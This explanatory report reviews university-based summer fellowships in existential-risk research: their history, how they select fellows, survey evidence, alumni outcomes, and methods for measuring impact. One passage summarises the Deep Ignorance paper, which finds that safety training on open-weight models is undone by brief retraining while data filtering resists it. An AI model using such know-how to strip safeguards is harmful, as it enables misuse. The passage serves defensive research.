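# University-based summer fellowships in existential-risk research: outcomes and criticisms

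## What are these fellowships, and whom do they admit?

University-based summer fellowships in existential-risk research pay students and junior researchers to spend eight to twelve weeks on a project about a threat to humanity's survival, advised by an experienced researcher. An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Standard examples are nuclear war, pandemics, extreme climate change and uncontrolled artificial intelligence. In practice, people use the term more loosely. Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), for example, treats "existential risks" and "global catastrophic risks" as synonyms for anything that could bring down human civilisation, though such a collapse might not be permanent.

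Four programmes account for most of the history of these fellowships: SERI at Stanford, CERI at Cambridge (now ERA), CHERI in Switzerland (now Pivotal, in London) and XLab at the University of Chicago. All four have advertised on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out from evidence how to do the most good. Many members consider existential risk one of their highest priorities.

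### A typical summer

ERA's 2023 programme is fairly typical. Each applicant outlined a project. Before arriving, those admitted refined it with a research manager, a staff member who helps fellows plan and finish their projects. Together they looked for a mentor, an outside expert on the subject, according to Trinity College, Cambridge's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme* (2023). The fellowship lasted eight weeks, with weekly mentoring and a desk in central Cambridge. ERA paid fellows at an annual rate of £31,200, or about £4,800 for the summer, and covered accommodation, travel and meals during working hours.

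According to ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the mentor in the current programme gives subject guidance in an hour-long weekly call, makes introductions and advises on where to publish. The research manager keeps the project moving and comments on the research only where their expertise overlaps with it. ERA also runs talks and workshops, with more than 30 speakers and 15 workshops over eight weeks in 2025. Fellows present their work at a closing symposium and submit written work, such as a working paper, a policy brief or documented code.

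Among the other programmes, Stanford's ends with a poster. According to *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab*, XLab's 2026 fellows set their own research questions and recruited their own mentors with help from staff. They received $10,000, a dormitory room and a meal plan. Pivotal relies more on mentors. In *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*, Häberli, Tilman and colleagues (2026) advised applicants to look through the list of mentors first, since a strong match with one of them can matter more than an applicant's background. Pivotal's stipend was £6,000, or £8,000 for senior fellows.

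### How the programmes developed

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) came first. Stephen Luby, a professor of medicine, and Paul Edwards, who directed Stanford's programme in science, technology and society, had been teaching a course on preventing human extinction that proved more popular than they expected. They launched SERI in May 2020 with the local effective altruism group. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020) reported that it would support 10 to 20 undergraduate projects at $7,500 each, with money from the American foundation Open Philanthropy. Applicants had to find their own mentors, and climate change was the most popular subject among them.

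The next year SERI moved the programme online and opened it to applicants worldwide. SERI's *Summer Research Internship Stanford Existential Risks* (2021) explained that junior researchers had few other options that summer, as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was not running its own fellowship. In 2025 and 2026 SERI took applications only from Stanford students, as it had originally. The 2026 fellowship paid $8,000 for ten weeks.

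Cambridge students and staff started the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) in April 2021. Its fellowship became a separate non-profit, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), in time for the summer of 2023. ERA said it chose a new name partly because people confused CERI with SERI, CHERI and other similarly named groups. More than 60% of the 2022 fellows at Cambridge were undergraduates.

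CHERI, the Swiss initiative, also ran its first summer fellowship in 2021, initially mainly for students with a Swiss connection. By 2023 it was offering eight weeks in person in Geneva (CHERI, 2023). It then renamed itself Pivotal Research and announced a move to London, mainly because Switzerland's network of people working on catastrophic risk was small, according to Pivotal Research (2024). Its staff had concluded that a fellowship alone is a poor way to build a new research hub, because it is seasonal and the fellows go home.

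The Chicago programme began as the Chicago School of Existential Risk, a twelve-week summer course on AI and biosecurity, and later became the Existential Risk Laboratory, or XLab. XLab's *Applications open! UChicago Existential Risk Laboratory’s 2023 Summer Research Fellowship* (2023) invited projects on AI governance, technical AI safety, biosecurity, extreme climate change and nuclear safety, with at least half the places going to AI. By 2026 the programme covered only AI, nuclear security and the overlap between them.

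ERA had narrowed sooner and further, dropping every subject except AI in 2024. It cited the strength of Cambridge's AI research centres and the early careers of its AI alumni. Biosecurity has since returned. ERA's *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship* introduced a separate eight-week programme on biological risks that advances in AI make worse, and in 2026 ERA lists biosecurity among its focus areas again. Pivotal ran its first biodefence fellowship from August to October 2026. Fellowships are also starting to run outside summer. *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2027* (Reuben, 2026) invited applications for a ten-week programme starting in January, with funded positions of six months or more afterwards for the strongest fellows.

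### What a summer is for

ERA has been unusually open about its theory of change, which is its account of how its activities lead to the results it wants. The version its staff published in 2023 has four objectives for fellows: to become more aware of existential risk, gain knowledge and skills for working on it, test whether a career in it suits them, and form connections with other researchers.

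Research output is not on that list. Yet a few months earlier, ERA's call for applications had put the projects first. It said that very successful projects would slightly lower the chance of extinction or permanent collapse, and that learning, skills and testing fit were together "a secondary goal". ERA's founder, Nandini Shiralkar, then told Trinity College, Cambridge that publishing was not the main aim and that the programme was more of a hub for building a community. The staff did, however, count sparse research output among the ways the programme could fail. ERA's order of priorities seems to differ from one document to another.

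The order of the four objectives matters because they compete with research for the same eight weeks. A talk on pandemics broadens the knowledge of a fellow studying AI regulation, but it takes an afternoon away from the paper. ERA also wanted fellows to develop their own ideas and run into the limits of those ideas. This is good practice for leading research later, but probably a slower way to get a usable result than joining a mentor's existing project. The programme succeeds at testing fit even when a fellow learns that she dislikes research, though her project may be of little use to anyone else. ERA's staff asked how they could tell real success from rationalising whatever happened, when both staying in the field and leaving it counted as success.

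One way to assess a fellowship is by its counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. If a fellow takes a job in AI policy that she would have taken anyway, the fellowship had no counterfactual impact on her career, however good the job. For a programme meant to change careers, choosing the fellows therefore matters at least as much as anything that happens in the summer.

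### How ERA chose its fellows

Competition for places was already stiff in 2022, but very unevenly so.

| Programme, summer 2022 | Applications | Fellows | Fellows as a share of applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERI | about 325 | 33 | 10% |
| CHERI | about 80 | 21 | 26% |
| CERI | about 650 | 24 | 4% |

Rates near CERI's have become normal. Häberli and colleagues put Pivotal's at around 3% in 2026.

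The fullest account of how a programme selects its fellows is *Hiring Retrospective* (OscarD, 2023), which covers ERA's 2023 round. ERA received 631 applications from 556 people, some of whom applied in more than one subject. Nearly half of the applications were for AI projects. The form asked for a CV, which staff gave little weight, and for answers to open questions about motivation, reasoning, experience and the chosen subject. Based on these answers, ERA invited 80 people to a half-hour interview with the research manager for their subject, who asked every candidate in that subject the same prepared questions.

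The staff then ranked candidates within each subject, roughly by an average that weighted the written application against the interview at 5 to 3. Scores were not comparable across subjects, so the staff used their judgement to decide how many places each subject got. ERA had planned for about 20 fellows but took 31, some of them remotely, because so many applications were good. It accepted 5% of applications and 39% of interviewees. Ten of the fellows lived in the United States and nine in the United Kingdom, and no other country had more than two.

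The staff admitted that the application form was too long. They had asked people to spend no more than two hours on it, but the 17 fellows who answered a later survey reported an average of 6.8 hours, ranging from one to twenty. These were all successful applicants, who may have put in more effort than the rest. If the other applicants took as long on average, 556 people spent about 3,800 hours competing for 31 places, which is close to two years of full-time work for one person. Pivotal has since cut its main form to under an hour for most people, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor an applicant names.

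OscarD also defended the interviews, because interview scores were only somewhat correlated with form scores and changed the ranking considerably. Joseph Lemien, a commenter on the post, objected that this comparison suffers from range restriction. ERA interviewed only people who had done well on the form, and form scores that lie close together cannot predict interview scores very well. The correlation would probably have been stronger across all 556 applicants, so the interviews may add less than they seemed to, and Lemien thought ERA might reasonably do without them.

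He is right about the statistics, but the conclusion doesn't clearly follow. The interview was meant to separate the 80 finalists, and it did put them in a different order. Nobody could tell from these scores whether the new order was better, because an interview that only added noise would also have reordered them. To find out, ERA would have to compare interview scores with what the fellows later achieved.

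### Committed applicants or newcomers

Even with better measurement, programmes would still have to decide which applicants to look for. An applicant who has already settled on a career in existential risk needs less introduction, will probably do more in eight weeks and is likely to stay in the field. She is also the applicant most likely to enter it without the fellowship. If, to use invented numbers, a fellowship raises her chance of working in the field from 80% to 85% and a newcomer's from 10% to 30%, the newcomer's place does four times as much good by this measure. But seven in ten such newcomers will still end up doing something else, so the programme that admits them will have a less impressive list of alumni.

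In 2022 the programmes differed in how much they favoured applicants who already knew the subject. CERI had 650 applications for 24 places, so it could select people who had already engaged with existential risk, and one of its organisers thought it might have done so more than other programmes. CHERI deliberately gave some of its places to applicants who knew less about the subject. Its staff thought these applicants were riskier choices but could benefit more, because committed applicants had a better chance of getting into something similar elsewhere. Most of these newcomers came through Swiss university newsletters, which reach students who never look at an effective altruism forum. Chicago advertised only to its own students, and about two thirds of its fellows were new to the subject.

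In 2023, the University of Chicago's XLab welcomed students with any level of previous exposure to existential risk. The later *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab* describes an ideal applicant who has "demonstrated commitment" to a career in AI safety or nuclear security and already knows the field's open questions.

ERA's turn to AI in 2024 started an argument about the same trade-off. ERA had pointed out that four of its six published alumni stories involved AI safety work after the fellowship. A former research manager for AI governance replied that the AI fellows had been more numerous and, on average, more senior, and that AI jobs had multiplied in the meantime. A former manager of the climate projects agreed that junior people find existential-risk jobs more easily in AI, but doubted that the fellowship made more difference there. This manager thought many of the AI fellows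 might have got those jobs anyway, since a few rejected applicants apparently had done something similar. Fellows in some other subjects had arrived with less background in existential risk, so the summer may have changed their direction more, though less predictably. The manager still leaned towards the switch to AI, without much confidence.

In 2023, ERA considered asking applicants what they would do if they didn't get a place, which would have helped identify the people for whom a place would make a difference. It decided against this because, according to OscarD, the staff did not want to give applicants a reason to make their alternatives look worse than they were. He acknowledged that favouring people without other good options might have increased the programme's counterfactual impact. A joint survey of the 2022 fellows asked the question after offers had gone out, which largely removes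 the temptation to exaggerate, but answers collected then come too late to affect who gets a place.

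## What do fellows gain from a summer, and is the research any good?

Most of the evidence on how these summer programmes compare comes from a joint survey in 2022, in which fellows at SERI, CHERI and CERI answered the same questions. The programmes do not seem to have published another since.

The survey had three questionnaires, for the start, middle and end of the summer. Of the 78 fellows, 68 answered at least one and 50 answered the last. The answers were anonymous, so each fellow invented a code to link their forms. The survey's author could match only 25 of the final answers to answers from the start, and only 20 people completed all three. The evidence on how individual fellows changed therefore comes from about a third of them, and people who fill in every form may well be the ones who liked the programme best. The author had helped design CERI's application process, but had not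 run its summer, and was candid about which questions had been badly worded.

### Commitment, contacts and enjoyment

When they arrived, fellows already gave themselves, on average, about an 80% chance of spending at least five years in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. That average had not measurably risen by the end, but it had little room to rise. CHERI's fellows, some of whom the staff had picked because they knew less about the subject, started with lower estimates and changed them more. Four of them lowered their estimates considerably, and the largest increase in the survey was also at CHERI.

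The Chicago programme used its own questionnaire that summer. One of its organisers reported that fellows new to existential risk came to see it as far more important, and that many now intended to work on it. The flat average in the joint survey probably reflects whom SERI and CERI admitted more than what a summer fellowship can change.

In the survey, fellows also said what they would have done without a place. The most common answers were an internship unrelated to existential risk, independent research or study, nothing career-related, and a job in effective altruism outside existential risk. Few seem to have had a similar fellowship lined up. This makes it easier to credit the programmes with what fellows learned about existential risk than with general research skills, which some would have picked up in an ordinary internship.

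Fellows typically rated their enjoyment of the summer at 8 or 9 out of 10, but these ratings are a weak guide to how much they learned. One CERI fellow reported losing 200 hours, about half of a ten-week programme, to organisational problems and rated their gain in research skill at 1 out of 10, but still rated their enjoyment at 7.

Networking was among the parts of the programme that fellows most often ticked as most valuable, along with learning to do research and becoming a stronger candidate for academic jobs. How many contacts they made depended heavily on whether they had met anyone in person. Fully remote fellows felt comfortable asking about 4 others in their programme for a career favour, such as an introduction or comments on a draft, compared with about 10 for everyone else. They expected to stay in touch with 2 people, compared with 5 for the others. Fellows who were together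 in person for only part of the summer reported about as many contacts of both kinds as those who shared an office throughout.

### Did they learn to do research?

Fellows rated how much the programme had improved their research skills on a scale from 1 to 10, where 5 meant as much as they would expect from an academic internship of the same length. The average was 5.7. They also rated how comfortable they would feel taking on a research project of a year or more, both at the start and at the end, and the average barely changed. A commenter on the results found it odd that fellows could have learned to do research yet felt no readier to do it.

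Part of the answer is probably that many fellows were already comfortable and had little room to improve. The average also combines many small rises with a few large falls. The fellows whose scores fell may have learned how hard research is, or they may have had a bad summer. Another explanation raised in the discussion is that fellows did not improve much but wanted to think they had. An average of 5.7 is compatible with that, because fellows who have never done an academic internship have to imagine one for comparison.

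The puzzle may also be smaller than it seems. Fellows ticked boxes to indicate what they valued, so the results show the order of the benefits but not their size. Learning to do research could rank near the top even if nobody learned very much.

As a sort of control, the survey included the same question about entrepreneurial projects, such as founding an organisation or running a conference. Comfort with these rose more than comfort with research in all three programmes, although the fellows had spent the summer doing research. The author took this as a sign that the programmes did nothing special for confidence in research, and that young people may just become a bit more comfortable with everything. That may be right, but fellows started out less comfortable with entrepreneurship, so they had more room to rise.

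Settling what fellows gain would take a rating of their skill by someone else, not more self-ratings. Mentors could provide one, though they might be generous. It would be better for fellows to write a short research plan before and after the summer, and for assessors to grade the plans without knowing which was which. CERI already had two people blindly assess the essays in each application, so this would not have added much work.

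ERA's own feedback from 2023 also suggests that research skill was the weaker side of the programme. On average, fellows rated the knowledge they had gained 8.4 out of 10 and their gain in research skills 7.1. (These are satisfaction scores, so they can't be compared with the 5.7.) Staff linked the gap to many fellows' complaints that they had too little training in the specific methods their projects needed. The staff had tried to provide some, but thought they had done so "rather unsuccessfully". Part of the difficulty was that a project on the theory of AI agents and one on treaties share few methods. The staff also thought the field offered junior researchers little training in what good methods look like.

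By contrast, ERA was well equipped to teach the subject itself. It ran 34 events with outside speakers in eight weeks, and many fellows singled out the opening two-day workshop and the reading groups. Fellows rated the events 7.7 on average. Their main complaint was that the events were arranged at the last minute, and one fellow rated their quality 9 but their organisation 2.

### Mentors and research managers

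Nearly all the 2022 fellows found their mentors pleasant, but they disagreed about how useful the mentors were. The ratings seemed to form two clusters. The author suspected that the wording of the scale partly explained this, because the bottom was labelled "not very useful" and some fellows may have given a very low number to express mild disappointment. If the clusters are real, some fellows gained a lot from their mentors and others rather little, so the average describes neither group well. Good mentors are scarce across the field, so a programme can't easily replace one who turns out to be too busy.

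The programmes also differed in who came up with the project ideas. Almost every SERI fellow said less than half of their project idea was their own, while most CERI fellows said more than half was. Despite this difference, fellows in all three programmes said they gained about as much skill as they would from an academic internship.

ERA's research managers are partly a safeguard against an absent mentor. In 2023 managers met each fellow for about an hour a week and spent another half hour preparing. ERA reported that most fellows still found it considerably more valuable to discuss the substance of their research with their mentors. They appreciated managers for being available, commenting quickly on drafts and reassuring fellows who doubted that they belonged in the program. Weekly goals also helped some fellows who planned too optimistically. One plan depended on code that turned out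 not to exist.

Some fellows thought the managers were too junior, and one felt their manager was not very invested in the project. Others wanted joint meetings with their mentor and manager, which seem easy to arrange. ERA warned that the fellows who skipped the survey may have been more critical.

### What became of the projects

Nobody outside the programmes seems to have graded a whole cohort's research. This would be hard, partly because some of the work is not public. Five talks from CERI's 2022 symposium, for example, are not public because the information could be dangerous or for other reasons. The available evidence is about individual projects, mostly ones that the programmes or their partners chose to write about. ERA said its own examples were not a representative sample.

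One 2022 project was about companies that make DNA to order. Customers can use this DNA to develop vaccines, but they could also use it to recreate an eliminated virus such as smallpox, so some companies screen their orders. Hanna Pálya and Oscar Delaney examined whether existing guidance on screening was technically feasible. They compared checking orders against a list of known dangerous sequences with using machine learning to predict what a sequence would do. When Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) described the project, the two had produced a policy briefing and were preparing an academic review paper. The review does not seem to have appeared.

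The fellowship's contribution here is fairly clear. It gave two junior people a stipend, the chance to work together and two mentors, one of them from CSER. Few fellows worked in teams that year, though many would have liked to, and none of those who did thought they would have been more productive alone. The two produced a briefing, which is useful if the right official reads it, but there is no public evidence of whether any official did. The project did count as experience, since Oscar Delaney's staff biography at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy mentions the research on screening.

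Another 2022 fellow, Sarah Weiler, spent her ten weeks surveying approaches to reducing nuclear risk and published the results as a series of forum posts. Afterwards, staff at CSER and ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe, approached her about a joint project. She thought this would have been very unlikely without the fellowship.

Claire Dennis, a 2023 fellow who had recently moved into AI policy, produced a formal report sooner. It covered the United Nations' possible role in governing AI, and she wrote it with co-authors from the UN University and the Simon Institute, which works on long-term governance. Those institutions probably brought the report readers that a new researcher would not have reached alone.

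The most impressive paper linked to these fellowships, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), is about AI models whose weights are public, so that anyone can download and retrain them. Developers can train such a model not to reveal dangerous knowledge, but a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, are usually enough to undo this. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues instead filtered documents about potentially dangerous biology out of the training data, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

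The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tasks. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on text related to biological threats, over ten times better than existing defences that developers apply after training. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. The experiments also covered only fairly small models and measured dangerous knowledge indirectly, with a multiple-choice benchmark. Still, this is serious research on an important problem, and much more than one would normally expect from a summer project.

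But the paper was not really a summer project. ERA provided part of Kyle O'Brien's funding, while the original idea came from Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a research group, and other organisations supplied the computing power. Several authors worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, a 2025 fellow who worked on the paper credits ERA with "a big counterfactual impact" on it and on how the team publicised it. The fellow gives details only about the publicity, saying that advice from a research manager, speakers and other fellows led to more effort to get the work in front of people at leading AI companies. That contribution may be important for a paper about what developers should do, but the experiments would probably have happened without ERA.

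### Is eight weeks long enough?

ERA's 2023 timetable shows how short a summer is for research. According to ERA, fellows had to submit an abstract by the end of the first week, present their progress in the fifth and hand in the final version in the eighth. That left about seven weeks for research, minus time spent on talks, reading groups and visits. A fellow whose first idea failed in week three would have had little time to try another, and there was no time for peer review.

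Unsurprisingly, much of the output arrives late or not at all. One 2023 fellow, who had studied whether protests could slow AI development, was still working on three forum posts after the summer ended. Another fellowship had 20 fellows working on AI alignment. Its organisers judged that at least six to ten had made interesting progress, but said the programme's main weakness was perhaps that fellows didn't turn this progress into shareable output in time. ERA's move to ten-week fellowships from January 2027 suggests that its staff also see a case for more time.

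The usual reply is that the project is mainly training. CERI cared more about fellows' later careers than about what they produced in the summer of 2022, and a year later ERA's founder also played down publishing. On this view, a policy briefing that nobody reads can still be a success if the fellows who wrote it do better work later. This seems a fair standard for undergraduates, who made up most of the 2022 cohort at Cambridge, since few people's first research project is worth much to anyone else.

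The reply that the point is training relies on the weakest part of the evidence, because the surveys don't establish that fellows become better at research. It also fits some current fellows less well. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists a researcher with a PhD on AI alignment and two earlier AI safety fellowships, and a former adviser to the office of Spain's prime minister. People like these may well gain from a summer at Cambridge, but they presumably don't need a practice project, so it seems reasonable to ask that their research be useful in itself.

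### Would a retreat do as well?

If contacts are the main benefit, there may be a cheaper way to provide them. CERI paid each of its 24 fellows £5,600 in 2022, about £134,000 in all, before accommodation, travel and food. One commenter on the joint survey suggested that if most of the value came from networking, anyone wanting to expand these programmes should do something quite different, such as running lots of retreats. Feedback from Cambridge's fellows gave this idea some support, as ERA reported that they overwhelmingly named networking as the most valuable part of the 2022 programme.

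CHERI's 2022 programme comes closest to testing how much time fellows need to spend together in person. Its fellows met for a week at the start and a weekend at the end, with some optional meetings in between, and otherwise worked remotely. They made up most of the partly in-person group, which reported about as many useful contacts as fellows who had spent the whole summer together. On these numbers, about ten days together provides most of the social benefit of a full summer in person.

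The ten days might not have worked alone. CHERI's fellows also shared eight weeks of research, with the same deadlines and staff, which gave them more reason to keep talking afterwards than people who only meet at a retreat. The projects also led to contacts. Weiler's invitation came after she had finished work on the same subject, and Dennis got to know her co-authors by writing a report with them. Similarly, ERA found in 2023 that introductions from mentors and managers, and conversations with speakers, seemed to help fellows more than its planned networking events. Most of the events planned for late summer never happened, partly because August is a bad month for them and partly because fellows wanted to get on with their research.

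The surveys also don't show what share of the value came from contacts, because fellows only ticked boxes or ranked the parts of the programme. The commenter's other suggestion, to ask fellows what percentage of the value each part had provided, would help, but it would be more useful to know whether those ten people would still answer an email two years later.

I suspect retreats are good value for people who already have a project and poor value for those who still need one. CHERI did not move towards retreats; the next fellowship it announced was in person throughout (CHERI, 2023), though there may have been other reasons for that.

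## Where do alumni go, and would they have got there anyway?

If a summer fellowship is mainly training, the results should show in what fellows do afterwards. The public records look good, with several placing about 80% of alumni in the field, but the way alumni were counted makes this evidence weaker. The records also don't show what the same fellows would have done without a place.

### The programmes' own records

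Staff at ERA estimated in 2023 that roughly 80% of their alumni were still doing work relevant to existential risk, including community-building, and 60% were doing research on it. They based this on some personal contact and "rough googling". Most of these alumni were still studying for degrees, so few had yet had to choose between a job in the field and one outside it. The figure is also close to what the 2022 fellows had predicted for themselves on arrival. The two questions differ, but a programme that changed nobody's plans could have produced the same number.

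Later that year ERA published profiles of six alumni, which it said were not meant as proof of impact. It was also carrying out an in-house evaluation that it might publish, but none seems to have appeared. ERA's current alumni page lists 27 of its more than 200 fellows as working on risks from advanced AI, at places such as the UK AI Security Institute and the RAND Corporation. ERA doesn't say what became of the others, so the list can't be used to calculate the share of fellows who go into this work. The list is also a little out of date, since it places Claire Dennis, who worked on the United Nations report, at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), while a profile on the same page places her at Microsoft.

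The six profiles are more useful than the list because they describe what people were doing before the fellowship. Iyngkarran Kumar thought it "highly likely" that he would not have had his job, forecasting the effects of advanced AI, without the fellowship. But he had already spent most of two years of his degree learning about AI risk, organised a reading group on it and written his dissertation on interpreting neural networks. Even if he is right about that job, he might have found a similar one anyway. Sarah Weiler, who had studied nuclear risk at Cambridge, went to work for the European Commission on early warning of conflicts. People could disagree about whether that counts as a career in existential risk.

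In 2026 Pivotal reported 129 alumni over seven cohorts. Some had gone to Google DeepMind, GovAI or the UK AI Security Institute, others had started PhDs, and a handful had founded organisations. Pivotal did not say how many took each path. It also offers up to six months of funding after the fellowship, and accepted about 90% of applicants for this funding in its latest cohort. A count of alumni outcomes soon after the summer will therefore include some people Pivotal still funds.

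PRISM Evals, one of the organisations that Pivotal's alumni founded, is also counted among the achievements of MATS, a larger AI safety fellowship that has trained some 450 people, mostly in Berkeley and London. Both programmes may well have helped, but adding up different programmes' records means counting some successes twice.

MATS has published a more detailed survey than either. In 2024 it asked alumni of its first four cohorts about their careers, and 78% of respondents were working on AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. This included 49% in a job or internship and 29% doing independent research, some of whom may have had generous grants while others were unpaid and looking for funding. Only 72 of about 157 alumni answered, a response rate of 46%. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if everyone who didn't answer had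 left the field, to 90%, if none of them had. Neither extreme is likely, though people who have left probably have less reason to respond. More recently, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security.

### A count across nine fellowships

The broadest count is Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which was online by February 2026. Clay went through 647 profiles of current and former fellows by hand and noted who had done more than one fellowship.

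| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

ERA's fellows were nearly twice as likely as the average to do another fellowship afterwards. Clay concluded that ERA feeds other programmes, which surprised him because it is about as hard to get into as most of them. ERA's strongest link was with GovAI; 13 people had done both.

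Clay thought it rather inefficient that more than a tenth of alumni did another fellowship. Commenters were less worried. One suggested seeing a fellowship as funding and mentoring for a career change, which takes some people three months and others six. Another compared it to students doing several internships before they graduate. That seems right for ERA's younger fellows at least. Catherine Brewer did ERA's fellowship in Cambridge after her first year at Oxford, later did a summer fellowship at GovAI, and now works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). She could hardly have gone straight into a job like that as a first-year undergraduate. But ERA shares the credit for her career with GovAI, and neither programme's alumni list shows how much each contributed.

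Clay also reported that about 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety. This is the least reliable figure in the dataset, because he used AI tools to extract the data and judged by eye who counted as working in the field, without a formal definition. He asked readers to treat it as a rough indication. He was encouraged that it matched MATS's figure, but when a commenter was very surprised it was so high, he agreed that it would be surprising if every fellowship kept as large a share of its alumni in the field as MATS does.

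The profiles are also incomplete in a way that probably flatters the programmes. Clay could only find people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, by his estimate a third to a half of all alumni. Someone who has gone into banking has little reason to keep an AI safety fellowship on their profile. If the profiles cover half the alumni, and only half of the missing ones are still in the field, the overall share falls from 80% to 65%. (There may be some bias the other way, since a few senior people remove such entries to avoid unsolicited messages.)

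Another commenter asked how many alumni had gone to the companies that build the most advanced AI, and into which roles. Clay estimated that 4.5%, or about 30 people, had gone into roles outside the safety teams. People who think these companies create the risk may count some of the 30 against the fellowships.

### Would they have got there anyway?

A selection effect occurs when a programme gets good results because of whom it admits rather than what it does for them. This is especially likely when a programme picks able applicants who are already committed.

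One partial remedy is to record what people were doing before they joined. When BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety, traced the participants in its 2022 alignment course, it used their applications to establish that only 18 of the 342 people it had accepted, or 5%, were already working on AI safety. With so few already in the field, the course could have led many others into it, but the low figure doesn't show that it did, because people tend to take a course on AI alignment when they are already thinking of working on it.

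In MATS's survey of its alumni, 78% of respondents said that a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. It would help to know how many said "probably". In the same survey, 30% said they would have taken part without any stipend. A critic of the programmes' evidence argued that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. That is plausible, but people will also work unpaid for a summer if they expect it to transform their careers, so a very effective programme would get the same response.

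ERA's decision to admit only AI projects in 2024 shows how easily alumni records mislead. ERA justified the decision partly by the AI careers among its six alumni profiles, but it had chosen those profiles itself. The former staff's point about seniority also concerns selection, because people with several years of work experience find jobs more easily, whatever they did in the summer.

The comparison with other subjects also rested on very few people. ERA had only had seven climate fellows, five of them the summer before, and the former manager of the climate projects thought that only three had been free to take a job for more than three months. The manager also pointed out that 75% of the 2022 fellows in one non-AI subject now had jobs or PhD offers on risks from AI, which seemed about as good as the AI fellows' record. Cambridge had 24 fellows that year across several subjects, so 75%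 may be three people out of four. Still, it suggests that ERA didn't need to restrict its projects to AI to supply people to AI safety.

The larger number of AI jobs is a reasonable basis for training people to fill them, so none of this makes the decision wrong. But when jobs are plentiful, a fellowship's placement rate rises whether or not the fellowship helped its alumni get them.

It also bears on replaceability, or how often someone equally good would have filled the job an alumnus took. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fellowship leads to 15 extra alumni getting jobs in AI safety. If the employers would otherwise have hired someone just as good for 12 of those jobs, they are better off in only three cases. The gain is larger if the people who lost out find other work in the field, but they may give up instead.

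Employers can answer this question better than fellows, who seldom know who else applied. Soon after an alumnus is hired, a programme could ask the hiring manager who they would have chosen instead and how much worse that person would have been. The programmes do not appear to have published any such answers.

### The audit of 2026 and the replies to it

The critic who raised the point about stipends, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 of the field's talent programmes in 2026, including ERA and MATS but not Pivotal, SERI or XLab. None of the 17 had published a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results, and one gave a full cost per outcome. The auditor used AI to find the figures and checked each against the live page, so the audit covers only what programmes have made public. In response, another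 programme, ML4Good, published an assessment it had previously shown only to a funder, and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme's main goal is to get talented people into AI safety as fast as possible, not to find people who would never have got there otherwise. The programme picks the strongest applicants, and he presumed they would go elsewhere if they had a better option.

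This is a fair account of what MATS is for, but to show that the programme got an alumnus started a year early, one still has to know when she would have started otherwise. In MATS's own survey, 10% of alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. The auditor answered that speeding people up is an easier goal to test, because the date of someone's first job in the field is easy to observe for both alumni and rejected applicants.

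Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results, and that it might do this better than outside evaluators who don't know the field. Others objected that independent analyses are normally more credible than in-house ones, and that choosing between grants is a somewhat different task from measuring what a programme changed. Kidd then agreed that a capable independent team would be best, but thought such people would be hard to hire. The funder's investigations may well be good, but other donors and students deciding where to apply can't use them until someone publishes them.

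Kidd opposed admitting some people to MATS by lottery, mainly because mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows and would not want to work with weaker ones. He also thought the results would take 6 to 18 months to show, which he considered a long time given how soon he expects very capable AI. These are serious objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to looking up what happened to applicants a programme has already rejected.

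### Comparing fellows with near-misses

Applicants who scored just below the admission cutoff are a natural comparison group. When MATS was accepting about 15% of applicants, Kidd wrote that many of the applicants it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers.

The auditor recommended a method called regression discontinuity. An evaluator plots whether each applicant later works in the field against their application score, then fits a trend on each side of the admission cut-off. The gap between the two trends at the cut-off is the estimated effect of the fellowship. If the cut-off is 7, applicants who scored 7.1 and 6.9 should be about equally able. If many more of the first group later work in the field, the fellowship is the likely reason.

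Comparing applicants just above and below the admission cutoff only works if staff kept to the scores. ERA ranked its 2023 candidates separately in each subject, so an evaluator would have to measure how far each applicant was from the cutoff in their own subject and check that managers hadn't moved anyone across it because they liked them. Programmes where individual mentors choose their fellows may have no single cutoff.

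The bigger problem is size. Imagine that 80% of ERA's 31 fellows from 2023 later work in the field, compared with 65% of the 49 interviewees it rejected. The gap is 15 percentage points, and its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 31 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 49) ≈ 0.19,

or about 19 points. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −4 to 34 points, so one cohort can't settle the matter. Pooling five cohorts of the same size would cut the margin to about 9 points, enough to tell a 15-point gap from none.

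Even then, the gap would partly reflect selection, because ERA thought the 31 were better than the 49. Comparing only people near the cutoff reduces this problem but makes the sample much smaller. With ten people on each side and the same rates, the margin of error is about 39 percentage points. Reducing it to 9 would take more than 180 people on each side, which is why the auditor wanted several programmes to pool their data.

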